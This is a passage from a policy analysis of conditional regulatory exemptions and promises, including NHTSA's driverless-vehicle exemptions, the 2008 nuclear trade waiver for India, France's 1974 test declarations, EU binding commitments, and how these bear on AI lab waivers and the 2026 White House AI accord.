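The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, has long granted temporary exemptions from its standards under 49 CFR Part 555. Many of those standards were written for vehicles with human drivers, so makers of driverless vehicles have become important applicants. NHTSA must find that an exemption serves the public interest and meets at least one of four statutory grounds, such as that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. An exemption on that ground lasts up to two years and lets the manufacturer build up to 2,500 exempt vehicles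 in any 12-month period. A manufacturer that wants more time must apply again.

NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) exempted the R2X, an electric delivery vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles an hour and no room for people. Nuro did not have to fit mirrors or a standard windshield, or limit how long the rear camera image stayed on after reversing. NHTSA compared the R2X with a nearly identical vehicle that met those requirements and concluded that the missing equipment would not make the R2X less safe, since neither version would carry a driver or passengers.

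This comparison did not test whether the R2X could drive safely. No federal standard covered automated driving, so NHTSA had no such rule to waive. But the statute lets the agency attach any terms it "considers appropriate", and it used that power to supervise the driving anyway:

- Nuro had to report every crash within 24 hours. It then had seven days to supply detailed data, including what the sensors recorded in the 30 seconds before the crash.
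- Every 90 days it had to report the miles driven, changes to the software, traffic violations and each occasion when a remote operator took over.
- After a cybersecurity incident that could affect safety, it had to stop all the vehicles at once and get NHTSA's approval before restarting them.
- It had to be able to order the whole fleet to stop, and it had to keep ownership of the vehicles for as long as they existed.

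The terms applied for the working life of Nuro's vehicles, although the exemption ran only from February 2020 to February 2022. Otherwise Nuro could have built 5,000 vehicles in those two years and then run them without supervision. If Nuro broke a term, NHTSA could end the exemption as no longer in the public interest. However, NHTSA said it had no legal basis to require a release inside the cargo compartment, because the standard requiring one did not apply to low-speed vehicles.

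Nuro applied in October 2018 and waited nearly 16 months for its exemption. A startup might run out of money in that time, and such delays help explain the SANDBOX Act's 90-day deadline.

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, received a newer exemption after NHTSA investigated its claim that a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals met federal standards. Vehicle makers in the United States certify their own compliance with these standards. According to NHTSA's *Investigation AQ23001*, the agency closed the case after granting Zoox an exemption for demonstrations in August 2025, on condition that the company remove or cover every statement that the vehicle met all the standards.

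NHTSA (2026) then granted Zoox a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, running from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The company may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but may not sell them to the public. As with Nuro, the agency accepted that the equipment was safe enough and used the exemption's terms to monitor how the vehicles drive. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately", according to Carrier Management (2026). That same month, Zoox had recalled its entire fleet of 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke.

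The main change since Nuro is that NHTSA can adjust the terms during the exemption. The agency issues an "operational authorization" that sets how the vehicles may operate, and can widen it as the technology improves. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* reports that the first terms require monthly reports and trained remote assistants at all times, and ban driving in bad weather. NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion, whereas the White House would have to wait for a breach under the SANDBOX Act.

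Even so, 2,500 vehicles may be too few to reveal rare harms. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 125 million miles. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a fleet as safe as ordinary traffic would be involved in one or two deaths a year, and a fleet twice as dangerous in three. A single year's figures could not reliably distinguish the two. Minor crashes and blocked fire engines are common enough to provide useful evidence much sooner.

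The agency may also find it hard to refuse an exemption. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a rule that makes vehicles eligible for an exemption even if they were built before it was granted. A company can now build a fleet before applying, then cite its investment as a reason to grant the exemption.

### Matching the form to the risk

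Self-classification suits claims that outsiders can easily test and that do little damage if wrong. A safe harbour from lawsuits is appropriate for harms that a court can remedy with money. It is a poor fit for catastrophes because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns, in which case the threat of a lawsuit would do little to make the developer more careful.

A regulator should give Marram, the hypothetical lab that promised to limit its training runs, a temporary waiver with a cap. The cap has to restrict whatever could cause the harm. Limiting a fleet to 2,500 cars limits the number of people it can hit, but limiting Marram's customers would do little if the lab could publish its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone who obtained them could copy the model without limit. The regulator should also keep the power to suspend the waiver when a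 new danger appears, even if Marram has kept its promise.

| Form | Who decides | What the developer declares | How long it lasts | What ends it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-classification (SB 1047 draft, AI Act Article 6) | The developer | That its model or system is not dangerous enough for the rule to apply | No fixed term | The developer corrects an error, or an authority or court rejects the claim | The developer is wrong and nobody checks |
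| Safe harbour from lawsuits (RISE Act, original SB 813) | A court, after a claim; under SB 813 a private certifier first | How the product works and its known limitations, or its compliance with a certifier's standards | While the developer meets the terms, or until the certificate expires | Recklessness, or a missing update that causes harm | The documents are in order but the product is unsafe |
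| Temporary waiver on application (SANDBOX Act) | The agency, with an appeal to the White House | The product, its risks and how it will reduce them | Two years, with up to four renewals | An uncorrected breach, or a refusal to renew | The waiver continues by default after a new danger appears |
| Capped exemption with reporting terms (Part 555) | The agency | That the vehicle is as safe as one that meets the standards | Usually up to two years; terms can outlast it | Expiry, a breach, or a finding that it no longer serves the public interest | The agency expands operations before rare harms can show up |

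## Writing the promise into the waiver: nuclear trade with India

An exemption's wording determines what happens if the holder breaks its promise. In September 2008 the 45 governments of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus on a text that opened nuclear trade with India. The same day, Indian officials and several of those governments gave incompatible accounts of what would follow if India tested a nuclear weapon.

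### The rule and why India fell outside it

The group's guidelines cover a list of reactors, fuel and related equipment. Under the version in force in 2008, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) document *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007), members should sell these items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it has accepted safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts such material to weapons.

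India had nuclear weapons, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1967. India's first explosion, in 1974, broke its promises to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. Supplier countries responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the safeguards rule the group adopted in 1992, India counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have had to open its entire nuclear programme to inspectors. It refused, so it could buy very little.

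In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek an exemption for India from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, argued that asking India to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty was futile, because the treaty could not admit it as a nuclear-weapon state and India would not dismantle its weapons. An exemption would at least bring 14 of India's 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards. Opponents objected that the group would be rewarding the country whose misuse of imports had led to the group's creation.

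### What India promised

In paragraph 2 of the waiver, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) took note of steps that India had "voluntarily taken" on seven commitments and actions:

- separating its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones in phases, and filing a declaration of the civil ones with the IAEA
- concluding a safeguards agreement for the civil facilities, which the IAEA's board had approved on 1 August
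- committing to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more authority to investigate, for the civil facilities
- not transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material as well as reactor fuel, to states without it
- operating an effective system of national export controls
- bringing its export lists into line with the group's and following the group's guidelines
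- continuing its unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests, and being ready to work towards a treaty against producing material for weapons

The list mixes completed steps with promises, and it doesn't limit how many nuclear weapons India can build. The testing moratorium dates from 1998, when India last tested, and the word "unilateral" suggests that India could end it alone.

### From "as long as" to "based on"

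The United States drafted the waiver. An early version, published by the Arms Control Association (2006), let a supplier trade only while that supplier was satisfied that India was still meeting its commitments. That condition was gone by August 2008. Kimball (2008), in *U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Guidelines*, blamed US acquiescence to Indian demands. A second 2008 draft, in Outlook India's *The New US Proposal*, partly restored the link between trade and India's commitments.

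| Version | Words linking the promises to trade | What follows if India tests |
|---|---|---|
| March 2006 draft | "as long as the participating Government intending to make the transfer is satisfied" | A supplier must stop unless it is satisfied that India still meets its commitments |
| First draft of August 2008 | "In view of the above" | No stated consequence; suppliers consult through regular channels |
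| Second draft of 2008 | "Based on the commitments and actions above" | If any supplier thinks consultation is needed, suppliers act under paragraph 16 of the guidelines |
| Final text, 6 September 2008 | "Based on the commitments and actions mentioned above", as India had reiterated them | If any supplier thinks consultation is needed, all must meet, then act under paragraph 16 |

Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. They wanted trade to end if India tested a nuclear weapon, and a ban on selling it enrichment and reprocessing technology. India demanded a "clean" exemption, without such conditions. Squassoni (2008) argued in *All Eyes on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that if India was serious about its moratorium, it should not object to a condition that held it to that promise. But India could sincerely intend not to test and still want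 to keep the option, both in case China or Pakistan tested and because it had tested some of its own weapon designs only once.

*Thirty words that saved the day* (Varadarajan, 2008) gives an inside account of the final talks in Vienna. The US negotiators were in an awkward position because, two days earlier, a congressional committee had released the State Department's answers about nuclear trade with India. In them, the department warned that American fuel guarantees would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. New Zealand and Ireland asked why the group should accept weaker conditions than US policy set. Russia and France, however, sided with India against automatic termination because they did not want a committee to force such a decision on them.

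Germany, which chaired the group, had been urging India for at least a month to issue a statement of its policies. In *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, issued on 5 September, Mukherjee (2008) said that India remained committed to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing", which was already its policy. According to Oneindia's *US hails Mukherjee's statement on nuke test moratorium* (2008), a reporter asked the US State Department whether the statement added any binding commitment. The spokesman replied that it referred to a number of commitments and recommended reading it.

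The statement still changed the mood in Vienna, because it gave the doubters something new to cite. The six continued to insist on a link between India's promises and the waiver, so Norway, the Netherlands and others proposed mentioning the statement at the start of paragraph 3. India agreed, believing this created no new obligation. At 2 a.m. on Saturday, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and China were still undecided. After more American pressure, all four had agreed by 11 a.m.

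The words "without prejudice to national positions thereon" were also added to the opening of paragraph 3. Lawyers use "without prejudice" to mean that accepting a text does not weaken a position someone already holds. Argentina and Brazil wanted the words to protect their own policy on access to enrichment and reprocessing technology, but "thereon" refers to all of India's commitments, including the moratorium. Governments could therefore keep their own views on whether a test must end trade. Indian officials welcomed the phrase because they thought it gave friendly suppliers more room to resist a demand for termination.

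### Two readings of one sentence

Anil Kakodkar, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said of tests in Rediff's *India's legal right to conduct N tests preserved* (2008), "We have made no legal commitment." Mukherjee had told Parliament that India had a sovereign right to test and would do so if the national interest required it.

Japan maintained that the group had granted the exemption on condition that India kept its commitments. In a statement quoted by Kimball (2008), it said that if India tested, "the logical consequence is to terminate trade". Most of the other governments that made statements agreed about the consequence. New Zealand expected the exemption to become "null and void".

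India's reading fits the text better. "Based on" gives the group's reason for granting the exemption, not how long it lasts. The drafters stated conditions explicitly when they wanted them, as in paragraph 3(a), which allows sales for peaceful use in safeguarded facilities "provided that" the sales meet the group's other guidelines. The drafting history also supports India's reading, since the holdouts asked for an automatic end to trade and failed to get it. Whether India's declaration binds it in international law depends on other tests, but even if it does, breaking it would not by itself end the exemption.

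Japan's reading is more useful for predicting what many suppliers would do. Paragraph 16 of the guidelines lists the explosion of a nuclear device as a leading example of a violation. Under it, suppliers should then consult promptly, consider suspending sales in the meantime, and agree on a response, which could include ending nuclear transfers. However, the group works by consensus, so one government could block a collective cut-off. If each of the 45 governments independently had a 98% chance of supporting a cut-off, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 40% (0.98^45 ≈ 0.40).

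The waiver permits trade without requiring it, so any supplier can still stop its own sales. That gives Russia and France far more power over India than it gives New Zealand, which sells no reactors.

### The condition in US law

The US Congress had already adopted the kind of condition that the six states wanted. Under its 2006 Hyde Act, a president's waiver for India lapses if the president determines that India has detonated a nuclear device after 18 December 2006. But a president who wants trade to continue can delay that determination, a temptation that also arose with US waivers for Pakistan.

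The Act also required the president to make seven findings before granting the waiver, including that India had filed a declaration of its civil facilities with the IAEA. Bush certified this on 10 September 2008, but eight days later an IAEA spokesperson said that India had "not yet" done so, the Arms Control Association reported. The precondition was a weak check because the official who certified it was also the waiver's main sponsor. When Congress approved the bilateral agreement that autumn, it required a further certificate about the declaration before US regulators could license exports. President Obama issued it in February 2010, after India had filed.

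An older law, the Atomic Energy Act, separately requires the United States to cut off exports after a test. The Carnegie Endowment notes that a president could waive the cut-off, but only after at least 60 days, and that Congress could vote against the waiver.

The bilateral agreement, called the 123 Agreement after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, gave India some protection against a fuel cut-off. In the U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), the United States agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve to cover disruptions over the lifetime of the reactors. If supplies still failed, the two countries would convene friendly suppliers, including Russia, France and Britain, to restore the flow of fuel. The fuel clause makes no exception for a disruption caused by an Indian nuclear test. Yet the Hyde Act makes it US policy to discourage other countries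 from supplying India once American exports have ended.

Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India* argued that the fuel assurances did not conflict with the Hyde Act, because they would lapse with the agreement if a nuclear test triggered the Act. The approval law, in U.S. Congress' *22 U.S.C. · Chapter 87*, supports that view. It states that nothing in the agreement supersedes the Hyde Act. But in its *Response by MEA Official Spokesperson to news report* (2008), India's foreign ministry said it would be guided by the 123 Agreement alone. Either side could end the agreement on a year's notice and stop cooperating sooner if consultations failed. *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released* (2007), an Indian commentary, complained that this let Washington end cooperation at will.

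American law therefore added a much clearer condition, but only for American exports. Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had warned that US companies would be at a disadvantage if the group's waiver lacked the same terms. After an Indian nuclear test, they would have to stop selling to India while foreign competitors could continue.

### What the checks cover

India's safeguards agreement took effect in May 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, and its Additional Protocol followed in 2014. India's declaration of its civil facilities is the baseline for verification, but India chose which facilities to declare. Its 2006 plan left eight of its 22 power reactors and its weapons complex outside safeguards, which is why the Arms Control Association expected the Additional Protocol to be largely symbolic.

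The suppliers also tell each other at each annual meeting which sales they have approved. This helps them detect a member that is selling too freely, but it doesn't show whether India is keeping its promises, and the waiver does not provide for regular reviews of India's compliance. The waiver also includes no way to detect a nuclear test, so suppliers depend on outside monitoring, such as seismic stations.

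Imported fuel can also help the weapons programme indirectly, in a way that safeguards on that fuel do not detect. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors use 350, which leaves 50 for weapons. If it then imports 300 tonnes for the reactors, it has 350 tonnes of its own uranium available for weapons. Inspectors could account for all the imported fuel and correctly report that nobody had diverted any. Weapons production would also depend on the capacity of the military plants, so the arsenal would not necessarily grow in proportion.

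Congress anticipated this problem, and the Hyde Act requires an annual report that estimates how much uranium India mines, how much of it has probably gone to weapons, and whether imports have affected how fast India produces them. The report's estimates could embarrass both governments, but they would not end the exemption.

Penalizing India for a nuclear test could weaken the checks. India's agreement with the IAEA allows unspecified "corrective measures" if foreign fuel supplies fail, and Kimball warned that India had suggested it could withdraw from safeguards if suppliers cut it off after a test. He also argued that IAEA standards, which the waiver mentions, do not allow India to withdraw on its own. If he is wrong, suppliers that cut India off would risk ending inspectors' access.

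### How the bargain stands in 2026

India has not conducted a nuclear test since 1998, and it reaffirmed its voluntary moratorium at the United Nations in October 2026, according to The Indian Awaaz's *India Reiterates Offer to Make Its Nuclear No-First-Use Commitment Part of a* (2026). This record is good evidence that India values the moratorium but weak evidence that the waiver works, because India had already gone ten years without testing when it received the waiver.

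The IAEA found that safeguarded material and facilities in India remained in peaceful use in 2025, according to El Balad's *صناعة المتفجرات.. الطاقة الذرية تكشف مفاجأة بشأن المنشآت النووية في الهند وباكستان*. India's nuclear arsenal has grown, but this breaks none of the seven commitments. The research institute SIPRI estimated that India had 190 warheads in January 2026, up from 180 a year earlier, according to Mint's *SIPRI's latest nuclear update should nudge India to spell out its position* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists also estimated 190 in September, including 30 for missiles still in production (Hindustan Times' *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads, including 30 for new missiles* (2026)).

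Trade has grown more slowly than the waiver's supporters hoped. In Business Standard's *Russia's Rosatom offers nuclear power plants to India for 100 GW target* (2026), Rosatom says it is the only foreign company building a nuclear plant in India. The American company Westinghouse is still discussing six reactors at Kovvada, according to Business Today's *Westinghouse plans 18 nuclear power plants in India by 2047*. The main obstacle for American suppliers was a 2010 Indian law that exposed them to claims after an accident. India capped that liability in December 2025 and published draft rules in August 2026 that would admit proven foreign reactor designs.

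For now, the country that set the clearest condition has few reactor sales to withhold. If India comes close to its target of 100 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2047, a cut-off could hurt it much more. A cut-off would also cost the suppliers more, so they might be less willing to impose one.

The vague text has also caused problems for India. In 2011 the suppliers decided to bar sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the treaty. Indian officials told The Hindu that the waiver rested on "mutual commitments" and that India expected the others to honour theirs. This was a fair complaint about the spirit of the deal, but it was hard to reconcile with India's earlier insistence that its own promises were voluntary. The text also weakened India's case, because it required any sale to satisfy the group's guidelines "as revised", so the group could narrow the exemption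 by changing the guidelines.

India has since sought to join the group. One proposed formula for admitting it would have required no nonproliferation commitments beyond those it made in 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG Membership Proposal Would Undermine Nonproliferation*. Because the group decides by consensus, India could also block a decision to cut off its supplies if it were a member.

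### Drafting rules

1. Tie the permission to the promise with words such as "only as long as". "In view of", "based on" and "noting" explain why the authority granted the exemption and leave open what happens when the reason disappears.
2. Copy the promise into the exemption. Paragraph 3 refers to a ministerial statement that also dealt with disarmament and thorium fuel. An Indian official told Varadarajan that if a supplier questioned India's commitments, India could ask why that supplier was not supporting its disarmament proposal at the United Nations.
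3. Define the breach as something that two people would recognise. A nuclear explosion qualifies, but a loss of "readiness to work with others" on a treaty does not. Marram's promise to use no more than 10^26 operations on any one model should say whether further training of an old model counts towards the total.
4. Separate what the holder has done from what it still has to do, and set dates for the rest. India could satisfy "committing to sign" an Additional Protocol without ever signing one. Where possible, the benefit should start only after the holder has acted.
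5. Say who decides whether a breach has occurred, and what happens if they cannot agree. The decision should not rest only with an official who wants the exemption to continue.
6. Make the checks outlast the exemption, as the US vehicle-safety regulator did with Nuro's delivery vehicles.
7. Deal with what the holder has already received. Kimball proposed that India return unused fuel after a test. If its reactors used 300 tonnes a year and it had a reserve of 1,500 tonnes, it could otherwise run them for five years after a cut-off.
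8. Limit a saving clause to the subject that prompted it. Argentina and Brazil needed only "without prejudice to national positions on enrichment and reprocessing".

### Paragraph 3 as a true condition

Applied to the test moratorium, these rules would produce something like this:

> Participating Governments may make the transfers described in this paragraph only as long as India carries out no nuclear explosion after 6 September 2008. If India announces such an explosion, or if five or more Participating Governments notify the Chair, with evidence, that one has occurred, all transfers stop at once. Participating Governments will meet within 30 days and may resume transfers only by consensus. India will return unused fuel to its suppliers on request. Safeguards will continue on all other material and equipment supplied under this Statement, whether or not transfers resume.

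The consensus rule would work in the opposite direction, as in a snapback, so a single friendly government could no longer keep trade going after a test, although it could still break the rules by selling anyway. The threshold of five prevents one hostile government from stopping trade with a false alarm. Five is also achievable, since six states held out in 2008. India would have to accept the duties in the last paragraph separately, because a decision among the suppliers cannot bind it.

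India would almost certainly have rejected this clause, and Russia and France would probably have objected too. The suppliers would then have had to choose between a weaker text and no waiver. Without a waiver, they would have given up safeguards on several more reactors. The wording of March 2006 was a reasonable compromise. It left the judgement to each supplier, so no committee could have forced Russia or France to stop trading with India. But after an Indian test, neither could easily have claimed to be satisfied that India was continuing its moratorium.

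## Giving the promise legal force

India promised not to test nuclear weapons, but the suppliers that opened nuclear trade with it did not make that promise a condition of the waiver. Such a promise can still bind the party that made it if some other law gives it force. A state can bind itself under international law just by making a public declaration. A company's promise usually needs something more, such as a regulator's decision, a signed undertaking or a law against misleading customers.

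### France's promise to stop atmospheric tests

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, to stop France testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France answered that the court had no jurisdiction and refused to take part. It kept testing in 1973 and 1974, despite the court's interim order against tests that dropped fallout on the two countries.

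In June 1974 the French president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground explosions after that summer's tests. France added in a note to New Zealand that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". This wording left France plenty of room to change its mind, but its later statements were firmer. On 25 July President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told reporters he had made it clear that this round would be the last. On 11 October the defence minister twice ruled out atmospheric tests in 1975. When someone remarked that he had dropped the qualification in the note to New Zealand, he confirmed it.

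In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that France's public promises to stop atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific were legally binding. Because these promises gave Australia what it had sought, the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the tests had been legal.

Under the court's test, a declaration binds a state if the state makes it publicly and intends it to create a legal obligation. Other states do not have to give anything in return, accept the declaration or reply to it, and the promise can be spoken or written. The court judges the state's intention from the words and the circumstances, and it reads a statement narrowly if it limits the state's freedom of action. The obligation rests on good faith, because other governments may rely on what a state has promised.

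The court read the French statements as a whole and gave most weight to the president's, since a head of state speaks for the country. France had addressed the whole world and must have expected other governments to rely on its word. The judges also refused to assume that France had kept an unstated right to change its mind at will. If the basis of the judgment failed, Australia could ask the court to re-examine the situation, even though France had withdrawn in January 1974 from the treaty Australia cited for the court's jurisdiction.

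Critics doubted that France had meant to bind itself. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro*, de Castro (1974), one of the six dissenters, saw no sign that France wanted to create an obligation with the force of a treaty. He thought France had announced a policy on national defence, which it considered a political matter, and that the court should not presume an obligation France had not clearly expressed. Australia's attorney-general had told the Senate in September that the French foreign minister's latest statement fell "far short of an undertaking".

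Franck (1975), in *Word Made Law*, defended the judgment, arguing that the court should ask whether other interested states could reasonably take a statement as a commitment, whatever the speaker privately intended. This is a good rule for anyone who has to rely on a promise, because it stops a state from avoiding its commitment by citing a reservation it never voiced. But the rule fits this case awkwardly, since Australia had more at stake than almost any other state and had said publicly that it heard no commitment. Franck concedes that the court, not Australia or New Zealand, relied on the French statements.

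The judges also had a practical reason for their decision. Franck thought France might well have ignored a ruling against it, and McWhinney (2024) notes that the court has no practical way to enforce its decisions against an unwilling state. The judges instead bound France to a plan it had already announced, so France had little reason to break the obligation. France never tested in the atmosphere again, but that is weak evidence that the obligation restrained it, because by then it could test underground.

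The obligation also covered only what France had promised. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its own case, *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France)* (1974). The court refused by twelve votes to three because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

The International Law Commission's *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006) turned these judgments and later practice into ten general rules. The commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its principles are not a treaty. Under them, a declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific, and a judge should resolve any doubt in favour of the narrower reading. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state because of the office they hold, while other officials need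 authority and can do so only within their own field. The state cannot withdraw the declaration arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on the declaration's terms on withdrawal, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

The court has been more cautious about treating unilateral promises as binding since 1974. Mali's president told an interviewer that his government would accept an African mediation commission's decision on its border with what is now Burkina Faso, even if the commission drew the line through Mali's capital. In 1986 the court found that he had not meant to create a legal obligation, partly because the two countries could easily have signed an agreement instead. France could not easily have done so in 1974, because it was boycotting the case.

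An authority that wants to hold a state to a promise should therefore ask for a public statement that the state accepts a legal obligation, made by someone with the power to bind the state. The statement should also set out when the state may withdraw. India's moratorium would be hard to enforce because Indian officials denied that it was a legal commitment. The principles apply only to states, so a lab's chief executive could not create an obligation under them by making a speech.

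### Commitments that a regulator makes binding

A company under investigation for breaking EU competition law can offer commitments to end the case. Article 9 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the European Commission to make them legally binding and close the investigation without finding that the company broke the law. The company still has to obey competition law, but it avoids the ban and the fine that a decision against it could bring, so the bargain works much like a conditional exemption.

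If the company then breaks a commitment, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its total turnover in the previous business year. It can also reopen the original case or impose daily penalties until the company complies. To impose the fine, it has to prove only that the company broke the commitment, not that it committed the suspected abuse, which could take years of argument about markets and their boundaries.

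Microsoft was the first company to pay such a fine. Opera, which makes a rival web browser, complained in 2007 that Microsoft was building Internet Explorer into Windows, according to Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert*. In December 2009 Microsoft settled the matter by committing for five years to show European Windows users a "choice screen" where they could pick a browser. The screen worked well at first. People had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013).

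But from May 2011 until July 2012, Microsoft failed to deliver the screen with Service Pack 1, an update to Windows 7, and about 15 million users in the EU never saw it. Microsoft (2012) blamed a technical error and said it had believed it was complying when it filed its latest compliance report in December 2011, about seven months into the failure. The New York Times, quoted by eWeek, reported that apparently nobody at the company or the Commission had noticed.

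Joaquín Almunia, the EU's competition commissioner, said "I trusted the company's reports were accurate", according to ITPro's *EU to revisit Microsoft browser case*. The Commission had not required a monitoring trustee, an independent person who monitors a company's compliance with its commitments and reports to the regulator. Alan Davis, a competition lawyer quoted by Out-Law News, was surprised by this but explained that regulators depend heavily on companies' own reports because monitoring is expensive. A trustee could have found the error cheaply in this case, by buying a few new computers and switching them on.

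In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, about €37 for each user who missed the screen. The fine was roughly 1% of Microsoft's annual turnover, a tenth of the maximum, and the Commission gave the company credit for cooperating. The mistake was apparently honest, but the regulation allows fines for negligence as well as intent. The fine came about eight months after the investigation opened, which is fast for competition law, but it did not help rival browsers that had lost users in the meantime.

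The procedure gives the Commission a lot of bargaining power. In a 2010 case about De Beers's purchases of Russian diamonds, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's commitments may go further than anything the Commission could have ordered after proving an infringement. A company that dislikes the terms can refuse them and contest the case, but it then risks the larger fine. Coglianese and colleagues see this kind of bargaining power as a danger in waivers too.

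### The same power over AI models

The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the EU. Before the Commission requests measures from a model's provider, its AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during that dialogue, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

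Suppose an evaluation found that a model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The Commission could ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. The provider might instead offer to block certain questions about biology and to test the block every month. If the Commission accepted the offer, the promise would bind the provider, which could keep selling the model.

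It is less clear what the provider would pay for breaking the promise. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose them on a provider that:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act
- withholds information or supplies misleading information
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation
- fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93

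The list does not include breaking a binding commitment. The last ground is the closest, but it covers measures the Commission requests, whereas under Article 93(3) the provider offers the measure. Article 101 mentions these commitments only as a factor the Commission must consider when setting the amount of a fine.

The Commission could argue that a provider that broke its commitment had also infringed its general duty to reduce systemic risks. It would then have to prove more than the broken promise, whereas against Microsoft that was enough. It could instead formally request the promised measure and fine the provider if it still did not comply, but the first breach would then go unfined. EU lawmakers could easily have avoided this problem by making the breach of a binding commitment a ground for fines, as they did in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms. Fines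 under that Act can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

Even if Article 101 covers such a breach, the maximum fine would be much smaller than in competition law. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion would risk at most €600 million, compared with €2 billion under Regulation 1/2003. The Commission has had its enforcement powers over these models only since August 2026, so the courts have not had time to settle whether Article 101 applies. Until they do, the Commission should state in each decision which duty under the Act the promised measures are meant to fulfil. That would make it easier to treat a broken promise as a breach of that duty.

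### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later set up and controlled the business that sells ChatGPT. In 2025 it wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has ordinary shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and had its offices in California. The attorneys general of both states supervise charities and could have sued to stop the change. In October 2025 OpenAI gave them written commitments. Delaware then issued a statement of no objection, and California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

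OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep the power to appoint and remove the new company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI also promised to give Delaware advance notice of significant governance changes and to remain in California.

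The attorneys general chose not to oppose OpenAI's transaction, much as the Justice Department does when it issues a favourable business review letter, but they did not waive charity law. Signed commitments to a public official have more legal weight than a blog post. If OpenAI broke them, an attorney general could ask a court to enforce them, based on both the undertaking itself and the law that protects charitable assets. Members of the public generally could not, because US courts mostly leave the supervision of charities to attorneys general.

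The undertakings are much stricter about OpenAI's structure than about its conduct. A court could easily tell whether the chair of the safety committee had joined the company's board. But the committee may stop a release without being required to, so OpenAI would break none of these promises if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released. The attorneys general also had the most leverage before the restructuring. Now that investors hold shares in the new company, a judge would be reluctant to undo the restructuring, so the realistic remedy is an order requiring OpenAI to change its conduct.

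### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page accord with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each company is supposed to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an external auditor should assess it independently. A committee of independent directors should receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

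Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force of its own, according to the National Law Review, because it sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It also does not define who counts as an independent auditor or require anyone to publish audit results.

The accord granted no exemption, but the companies may have received something close to one. When a government holds back from regulating because of a pledge, it gives companies much of the benefit of an exemption without attaching a condition. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the outcome as a decision that the United States will stick to self-regulation. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its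 steps into law "over time".

#### How the law on deception might apply

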